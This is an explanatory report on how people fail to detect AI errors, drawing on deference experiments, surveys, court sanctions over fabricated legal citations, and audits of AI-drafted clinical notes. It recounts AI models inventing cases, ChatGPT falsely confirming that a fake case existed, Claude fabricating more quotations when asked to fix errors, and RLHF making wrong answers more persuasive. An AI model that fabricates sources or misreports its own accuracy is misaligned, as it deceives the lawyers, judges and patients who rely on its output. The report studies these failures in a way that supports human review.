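Law students can recognize some errors from what they have learned, but the participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) mostly could not. They answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The AI was right on 75% of the questions. Like typical users of these products, the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

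In one experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they guessed and stated their confidence, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, and answered again. They typically spent about 7 minutes on a question and had no access to outside sources. The researchers had recorded the model's answers beforehand, and exactly one of the four was wrong.

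Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. Since the model alone was right 75% of the time, they would have done better by copying its recorded answers. In the 192 cases where the model's recorded answer was wrong, participants gave the right answer 72 times (38%), less often than if they had tossed a coin. Their overall accuracy implies that they gave a wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where the model's was right. If we treat the 38% as a detection rate and the 18% as a false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.6, where zero means that a person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

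Even the 38% figure overstates how well the participants did. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules by consulting another source or seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, in which someone drew contradictory statements from the model or worked out the right answer by probing it in different ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions will fail when a model is consistently wrong.

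Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, to make them consider the alternative before settling on a view. These participants deferred less to the model. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also right more often when the model was wrong.

It is less clear whether the arguments made participants better judges. Accuracy across all questions was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the researchers found no significant benefit in their planned test. They also found no clear evidence that the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved toward right answers and how far toward wrong ones. Participants may have become more skeptical of everything the model wrote. But they did not do noticeably worse when the model was right, and because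 it was right on three quarters of the questions, the overall average would understate a real improvement on its wrong answers. The improvement on wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a study designed to test it.

The other experiment allowed a much stronger check than seven minutes with a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read a reasoned answer from GPT-4 and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final answer. About half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help people check its answer.

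| How participants reached their answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| **Experiment with 192 people** | |
| Own guess | 55% |
| Conversation with the model | 69% |
| Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| **Experiment with 106 freelancers** | |
| GPT-4's answer, then online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its research questions, then online research | 73% |
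| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Online research without AI (10 additional people) | 73% |

A participant who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research. The research questions did not help, possibly because many were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to guide a non-expert productively.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened in both groups, and also among the participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

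Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became surer of an answer whenever they found support for any of the claims in it. For example, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the sentence piece by piece. A reader can confirm the words for "at the funeral" in a dictionary, but both options begin with those words, so this gives no reason to prefer either one.

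Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation, because the easiest web pages to find may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. If so, people who had never seen GPT-4's answer would also have become more confident in the wrong option. To test this, researchers would have to track the confidence of a large group who researched the same questions without an AI answer.

Only ten people worked without AI, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so their scores are weak evidence. Their average was almost the same as in the other groups, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who had seen the answers clustered around the model's own 75%. An AI answer may therefore help weak researchers while holding back strong ones. If so, this is a problem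 for professional review, because the person who signs a document is supposed to be a strong researcher.

An earlier study had found that people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though harder questions may have prompted longer conversations. They think some of the original gains came from participants relying on their own knowledge where they had it and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy catches an error only if the reader already knows the subject, so it should work better for a cardiologist reading about the heart than about the skin.

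The type of task may also matter. A review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI tended to perform worse when making decisions and better when creating content. That fits the results for the law students, whose written work improved, and the lay readers, who had to decide whether an answer was right and did no better than the model.

Developers often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that this training can make wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate.

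### What people say about checking

In surveys, most people say they check what AI gives them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, who described in their own words whether they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all. Three of the five authors work at Google, which makes generative AI products.

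"Checking" ranged from searching for the same information elsewhere to reading the text for tone. Only 25% described comparing the output with another source. The true share is probably higher, because people answering an open question leave things out.

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the reader spots none of the errors. For example, a reader who does not know the literature has no reason to look up a fabricated citation that is correctly formatted.

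Some respondents checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Biro and colleagues suspected similar complacency in physicians. Other respondents objected to the extra time checking takes. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Almost 82% knew that submitting invented cases to a court can lead to contempt proceedings, yet 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-check what AI gives them. The survey used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

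Students who reported encountering fabricated citations several times scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how often they verify, compared with 2.8 for those who reported never encountering one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may teach students to check, but note that the survey cannot establish this. It is at least as plausible that students who check more often discover more fake citations. Some of the 21% who reported no encounters may have seen several without knowing it because they never looked them up.

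About 71% of the students had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The *BMJ* trial gives some reason to doubt that a short course would have lasting effects. The comparison is imperfect, though, because judging a study's methods is a difficult skill, while looking up a case is a routine that a law school or firm can require for every citation.

These surveys are consistent with the experiments, because a person can check often and still miss most errors. All 106 freelancers in Recchia's study could truthfully have said that they always checked the AI's answers, yet they were no more accurate than the AI. A survey could measure detection more directly by asking people how many statements they looked up in the last AI-written document they used, and how many of those turned out to be wrong.

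## Court cases over fabricated citations

According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions by October 10, 2026 in which a court or tribunal dealt with material that AI had apparently invented or distorted, usually legal citations. These errors arose in real cases, and hundreds of them got past a lawyer who could lose money, clients or a license over them. Judges often order that lawyer to explain who wrote the document and how it was checked, so their opinions describe failed reviews in more detail than most experiments do.

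### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers answered that a bankruptcy had paused that time limit, but several of the decisions they cited did not exist.

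In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reconstructed how a brief came to cite made-up cases. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had practiced for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and its answer cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. In every prompt the judge quotes, Schwartz asked for support for one side.

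Schwartz never had the full text of any of the invented decisions. He used the firm's research service to confirm two of the cases ChatGPT had given him, but he couldn't find the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented ones. His testimony leaves unclear whether he looked for it before filing the brief or only before a later filing.

Schwartz could not practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief on March 1, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases it cited, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

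Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed the decisions were unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

LoDuca had no evidence of an error because he did not look for any. Schwartz had a failed search and a written warning, but explained both away. In terms of signal detection theory, his problem was more a reluctance to object than a lack of sensitivity.

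The court could not find the cases either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce them. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated and Schwartz had compiled. The *Varghese* opinion first describes a suit over the death of George Varghese, then a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight. It breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and found that LoDuca would have seen that it made no sense from the opening passages alone. With the excerpts in hand, a reader could have caught the problem without a legal database.

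Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His first affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the filings and that the answer had misled him. His second placed the exchange after the judge had threatened sanctions in May, when Schwartz already suspected that the case was fake. The judge treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Asking ChatGPT was a poor check at either time, because the same model had made the error.

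Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT on May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's warning. On June 22, Castel ordered Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders.

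### What a signature promises

Mata's lawyers broke Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in US federal trial courts. Under the rule, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies a belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An honest belief is not enough without some checking. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a cited case does not exist may not keep relying on it.

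The standard for sanctioning a lawyer who checks citations poorly depends partly on who raises the problem. Judge Castel explains that an opponent who asks for sanctions needs to show only that the lawyer acted unreasonably, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge in his circuit who acts without such a request must find bad faith. Castel had acted without a request, so sloppy research alone would not have justified the penalty. He found bad faith because LoDuca made no inquiry and Schwartz did not disclose that he had looked for cases and could not find them.

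Every lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for Lexos had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented legal authority, though it spared one of them further sanctions. In Delaware, three lawyers broke professional rules with a brief that cited false AI-generated authorities, but only two had to pay $3,000 sanctions. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

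English law imposes much the same duty through the professional rules for barristers and solicitors. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. Courts can publicly criticise lawyers who breach the duty, order them to pay costs or refer them to their regulator. A lawyer who submits material to the court knowing it is false, or not honestly believing it is true, can face up to two years in prison for contempt.

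The judgment covers two cases. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a man seeking emergency housing. She denied using AI, and the court did not establish where the cases came from. It concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and lied about it. Either would have been contempt, but the court referred her to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior. Another judge had already ordered her and the law center that hired her to pay £2,000 each.

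In the second case, a businessman suing a bank for £89.4 million did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application.

A tax tribunal had earlier suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure. Sharp did not think this would materially reduce the risk, and called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard".

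### How penalties grew

The harshest penalties have become much more severe since 2023. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama disqualified lawyers from the case, whereas a fine would have let them stay on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026, penalties and costs totaled about $110,000, the largest sum Vaquill AI found for any US case involving a lawyer.

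The Oregon lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup rather than a correction. According to the blog Kaizen, the judge also found that the client had probably generated the AI text herself. If so, the lawyers, like the English solicitor, had signed research by someone with no legal training.

In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, fined two lawyers $15,000 each. It also ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for three appeals and double the usual court costs. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John K. Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in their briefs. When the court asked for an explanation, the lawyers replied that its order was void because a clerk had signed it. Both had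 been disciplined before for a lack of candor toward courts.

LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. The court did not need to, because lawyers have the same duty to read the cases they cite whatever tool they used to find them.

In October 2026, a judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, so the client may have lost more than the lawyer.

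The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson on November 24, 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not contain them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The judge fined her $7,500. The suspension was also for misconduct unrelated to AI, including neglect of clients who later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it is a poor measure of how severely a court would punish fake citations alone.

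The typical penalty has hardly grown. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, and the median was $3,000, less than the penalty in Mata's case. Some courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that declined, over one judge's dissent, to sanction a lawyer for such errors.

Much of the variation in penalties depends on how a lawyer behaves after someone finds the error. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months and fined each $2,500, also noting that they might have received lesser sanctions if they had disclosed the errors early. A large penalty is therefore weak evidence that the original review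 was unusually careless.

Bush justified the $15,000 fines partly by saying that smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate", since new cases kept arriving. That doesn't quite follow, because even if the smaller fines made each lawyer more careful, cases could still rise if many more lawyers began using AI.

### Who appears in the database

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries.

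The database has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reported 129 cases around May 2025. On May 17, 2026, the database had 1,455. It grew by another 729 in less than five months, about five a day, although some of these may be older decisions that were found late.

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. In 885 of the U.S. cases (59%), the person who filed the material had no lawyer. Another 587 (39%) involve lawyers, and the rest involve others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

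People without lawyers may not know how to check a citation. Sharp recounts an English case in which a taxpayer gave a tribunal nine invented decisions, which she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. When the tribunal could not find them, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real. She did not know that tribunals publish their decisions on free websites.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, analyzed 114 US cases involving lawyers or paralegals up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. This fits the idea that errors survive when no colleague is available to check. But most law firms are small, so these figures do not show that small firms are more likely than large ones to file fake citations. Comparing them would require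 knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes.

A single brief often contains all three kinds of error that Charlotin labels (fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented), so the labels do not sort the cases into separate groups. The mix can vary a great deal, as four sets of filings show. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, every authority the briefs cited was real.

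| Filings | Nonexistent authorities | False quotations | Misrepresented authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata's lawyers | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| English claim against a bank | 18 of 45 citations | Many | Many |
| Wilson's brief against Cleveland | 4 | Some | 7 |
| Farris's lawyer | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The figures for Mata's lawyers come from Charlotin. Checking only that each cited case exists would have caught the largest group of errors in Mata's filings but none of the errors in Farris's.

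### How errors got past the lawyers who signed

John Farris was appealing an increase in his prison sentence for leading others in a drug-trafficking scheme. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had never faced discipline in a 40-year career. A member of Howe's staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours, and he repeated the process for a second brief.

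The drafts cited real decisions for things they did not contain. One passage stated that in *Washington* the court had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. Another quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. The quotation does not appear in the decision, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

Howe accepted that he had not adequately verified the draft. He spent his six hours supplementing it, which a lawyer can do without opening the cases it cites. Looking up *Washington* would have confirmed that the case existed at the citation given and concerned the right kind of sentence increase, but he would have had to read it to learn that the court had ruled the other way.

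The judges became suspicious because Howe had filed the brief under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found the false quotations when they reviewed the brief's substance, and might have found them even without the file name. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit denied Howe payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and ordered new briefs, which delayed the case further for Farris.

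Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, and he may have expected a tool from a legal publisher to be safer than a general chatbot. Like Vincent AI, such tools retrieve sources and write from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a real one.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several legal research tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The UNC Law Library gives the hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. Because a real case cited for the wrong point also counted, these rates do not measure how often the tools invented cases. Pfefferkorn lists the products as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 also in the test. The figures describe products from two years ago, so they do not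 show how often current tools err.

Howe knew that his draft came from AI, but in *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*, before the Connecticut Supreme Court, a lawyer reported that he did the research on Lexis and wrote the first draft of the brief before using ChatGPT to organize and format the text, remove repeated arguments and meet a word limit. ChatGPT also made changes that he did not notice. Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap* quotes his February 2026 memorandum, in which he explains that he later corrected the errors by manually checking quotations and formatting against the sources.

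His account is plausible, but it is also the most flattering one available to him, and nobody seems to have tested it. If it is accurate, a reviewer could have checked every quotation in the first draft and reasonably trusted it, and the brief would still have contained errors when it reached the court. To catch them, the lawyer would have to check the quotations after the last AI edit or compare the checked draft with the final version line by line.

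An expert witness in a Minnesota case about deepfakes gave a similar explanation for citing academic articles that did not exist. According to Midwest Frontier AI, he had left placeholders in his draft reminding himself to add references, and ChatGPT probably treated them as instructions to supply references. He then pasted the edited text back into his document, and the other side's lawyers found the fake citations.

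Asking AI to correct errors can introduce new ones. In *Brooks v. Lowes*, a lawyer had Claude, Anthropic's model, generate a brief and gave the draft to a human law clerk, who found that some quotations were invented. The lawyer then told Claude about the errors and trusted it to correct them, but Claude fabricated more material, according to Reason's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one of the American cases that Sharp summarizes, a judge in California told the lawyers about two suspicious citations. The lawyers treated these as a complete list, removed them, and resubmitted the brief, which still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Finding one invented case in a draft sharply raises the chance that there are others, so the sensible response is to check every citation again.

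The firms in that case included K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers and had not checked research that others sent it. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, apologized in April 2026 for AI errors in a court filing. Large firms have more people who could check a citation, but each of them may assume that someone else has done it. The English law center had explicitly made that assumption, relying on specialist barristers without verifying the cases they cited.

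Lawyers often say they lacked time. When three lawyers apologized to a California judge in May 2026 for "phantom" quotations, one said he had used Claude to draft the motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Time pressure is a better excuse for misreading a long decision than for citing one that does not exist, because looking up a citation takes only a minute or two. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could do this, and software can also check that a cited case is real.

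### When opponents and judges miss them too

In a lawsuit, at least two people besides the signer read every document. The opposing lawyers have a strong reason to find errors, and they often do. Avianca's lawyers, the city of Cleveland and the housing authority in the English case all reported fake authorities. In the fireworks litigation that led to the Sixth Circuit's fines, a footnote in the city's brief prompted the judges to look more closely.

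Opponents sometimes find subtler errors as well. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff told the court that a federal government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented the holdings of real cases, and the court checked and agreed.

But opposing lawyers may not check the citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the defendant cited several nonexistent cases in trying to send a dispute to arbitration. The plaintiff's lawyers did not mention the problem, which the court found through its own research. The court then asked the plaintiff's lawyers why they had missed it. They had won on the ground that the arbitration agreement did not cover the dispute. Lawyers with a good argument of that kind may see little point in looking up the other side's precedents.

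In the English case against the bank, a barrister saw the papers with the false citations. According to the solicitor's side, he advised against making the application but did not warn that the authorities were fake. The court noted a dispute about exactly what he advised. If the solicitor's side is right, his advice was sound but left the errors in the document, much as many of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers correctly rejected a paper after naming only a few of its flaws.

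In a Mississippi case from June 2026, both sides used fabricated citations, so neither could be relied on to correct the other, and only the judge was left to catch the errors.

Judges can miss citation errors too. In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case, errors made it into the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitral award over similar errors. Errors in an order or award are more dangerous than errors in a brief, because everyone expects a brief to argue one side, while an order or award decides the case. Later readers also have less reason to doubt a citation when a judge appears to have approved it.

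### What the record cannot show

Court records contain only the errors that somebody caught, and the number that nobody catches could be large. If the lawyer who signs a filing, the opponent and the judge each caught half of the errors that reached them, one error in eight would get past all three. The real share could be much higher, because an error that is hard for one of them to see is usually hard for the others too.

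The public record probably overstates the share of errors that are invented cases. Anyone can search a database for a citation and show the judge that no such case appears. Showing that a brief misreads a real decision is harder, because someone has to read the decision, and the other side can often reply that its reading is fair. An example from Bush is *Jones v. Hamilton County*. The brief's citation led to unrelated decisions, but the court had issued a real decision under that name, and it supported one of the points for which the brief cited it. The brief also cited it for the claim that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain sanction, although the court had upheld that sanction in the real case.

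The judges could prove that error because it was plain. They left out typos and arguable misrepresentations, and wrote that including them would have made the count far higher. A database built from such opinions omits the same kinds of errors.

People also misdescribe sources without AI. In summarizing Mata's case, Sharp wrote that the judge imposed $5,000 on each of the two lawyers and on their firm, when the penalty was $5,000 in total. The error, in a judgment about the duty to check sources, did not affect the outcome, but a reader can detect it only by reading the American order.

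Because of such mistakes, we would need to know how often lawyers misquoted and misrepresented cases before they had language models, but the database has no comparison group of that kind. It is also often unclear whether AI was involved. Vaquill AI found that 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries record the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". An invented case with a realistic name and citation is strong evidence of AI, since few lawyers would risk their license by making one up, but a misread case isn't strong evidence because lawyers have always stretched precedents.

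The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown, so the case count cannot be used to calculate an error rate. US lawyer entries rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, about 2.25 times the earlier pace. The error rate would be unchanged if lawyers' AI-assisted filings grew by the same factor, and would have fallen by more than half if they grew fivefold. Opponents and judges may also have become more alert, which would raise the count without any change in what lawyers file.

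A random sample of ordinary court filings would measure how often false and misread authorities reach a court, whether or not anyone caught them. Researchers would have to open every cited case, check the quotations, judge whether the case supports the point, and do the same for filings from before 2022. Four hundred briefs with 20 citations each would mean checking 8,000 citations.

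## Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes and government reports

An audit can measure how many documents in a set contain errors, which court records can't do because they start with an error that somebody caught. But auditors of AI-written documents mostly examine drafts, and the error rate in signed documents is different because reviewers correct some drafts before signing. Suppose one tool makes errors in 30% of its drafts, and reviewers correct 90% of those. A more accurate tool makes errors in 10% of its drafts, but reviewers trust it more and correct only half of those. The first tool leaves errors in 3% of signed documents and the second in 5%.

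### How often drafts of clinical notes contain errors

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record consultations, transcribe them and use a language model to write the clinical notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 note sentences they labeled, about 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated. The notes also omitted relevant content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

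The clinicians classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, *For the record*, 2026). They classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, so major hallucinations made up about 0.65% of note sentences and major omissions affected about 0.58% of transcript sentences. A transcript is usually much longer than the note made from it, so major omissions were probably more common than major hallucinations, although a typical hallucination was more serious than a typical omission.

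At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if hallucinations occurred independently. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases.

Asgari's figures pool 18 experimental set-ups. The researchers refined the instructions to the model, which reduced major errors below the rates that others had reported for human note-takers. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of hallucination rates from earlier research, in which Asgari's rate is the lowest and 61.6% is the highest. Some of that spread may come from counting sentences in one study and whole documents in another.

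Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in ordinary use. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used it for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts for four types of error and rated the risk of each from 0 to 5. One type, accidental inclusion, was something said in the visit that the draft recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person.

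| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

About a third of the drafts had at least one of these problems, and 19 (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. Those included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it. As in Asgari's study, omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious.

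The physicians assessed notes of their own visits, usually on the same day, so they knew what the patient had told them. But they were also responsible for catching the errors, so any hallucination they overlooked would stay in the note and be missing from the table. Since physicians miss many planted errors, the table could leave out many hallucinations. If they noticed half of them, as Bedi's clinicians did when editing AI summaries, the true share of drafts containing a hallucination would be closer to 23% than to 11.5%.

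The counts also seem to leave out errors rated 0. One of Taylor's examples of a 0-rated error is advice about substance abuse that the physician never gave, which is a hallucination even if harmless. Most of the physicians assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, and all had volunteered to try the scribe early.

Biro and colleagues, who ran the experiment on patient messages, also tested two commercial scribes in simulated visits. They found errors in 70% of the draft notes, according to *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026). That is about twice the rate the Davis physicians reported. Self-assessment, different products and a different definition of an error may each explain part of the difference.

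### Old facts presented as current

Nakano and Imura studied a harder writing task, the summaries that physical, occupational and speech therapists at a Kyoto hospital write when a patient leaves rehabilitation. An AI drafted these summaries from weeks of medical records. Nakano and Imura, both physical therapists, compared 11 drafts with the records and found 19 hallucinations and one omission across 9 of them.

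Twelve of the 19 hallucinations were classed as contextual. These were mostly outdated information given as current, such as an early test score or the amount of help a patient had needed some time before discharge. Six were fabrications, including illnesses the patient did not have. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 contextual errors.

An outdated score is hard to catch because it is genuine. A therapist who searches the record for the number will find it under the right patient's name, and must then notice that a later assessment replaced it. Like a misrepresented source in a legal brief, the score passes a quick check. The Davis figures provide little evidence about this kind of error, because a scribe that works from only one conversation has fewer old values to confuse with new ones.

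Therapists had to correct every draft before it became final, and Nakano and Imura counted errors before that step. The median time to produce a summary, including checking, fell from 23 minutes to 10. Nobody audited the finished summaries, so it is unknown whether ten minutes was enough to find the outdated scores.

Summaries written by doctors also contain errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had both GPT-4 and British primary care doctors summarize 70 invented patient records. Other doctors, who could see the records, then rated the summaries. They noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors', and GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important.

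The raters were not told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. They identified only one of GPT-4's errors as a hallucination. The summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's blood sugar control was worsening. The doctor had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Worsening blood sugar control is the usual reason for raising such a dose, so a reader without the patient's record would have no cause to question the summary's explanation.

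### What clinicians change before they sign

The best way to measure the effect of review would be to compare the same notes before and after it. O'Kane and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes were transcribed by speech recognition software, whose errors are often misheard words. These tend to be easier to notice than a well-written sentence about something that never happened, so review may remove a smaller share of the errors in notes composed by a language model.

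Researchers studying AI scribes have mainly measured how much clinicians edit the notes. At Davis, the scribe's vendor could supply editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, though averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

About two thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problem, so an unedited note may have needed no changes. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the unedited notes contained errors. If serious errors were as common in them as in the assessed drafts, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. Physicians probably leave the better drafts alone, which would lower that number, but the estimate excludes notes that a physician edited without catching the error.

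The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Forty-one percent correct nearly all of it, while 16% correct a tenth or less. The last group may get unusually good drafts or notice fewer errors.

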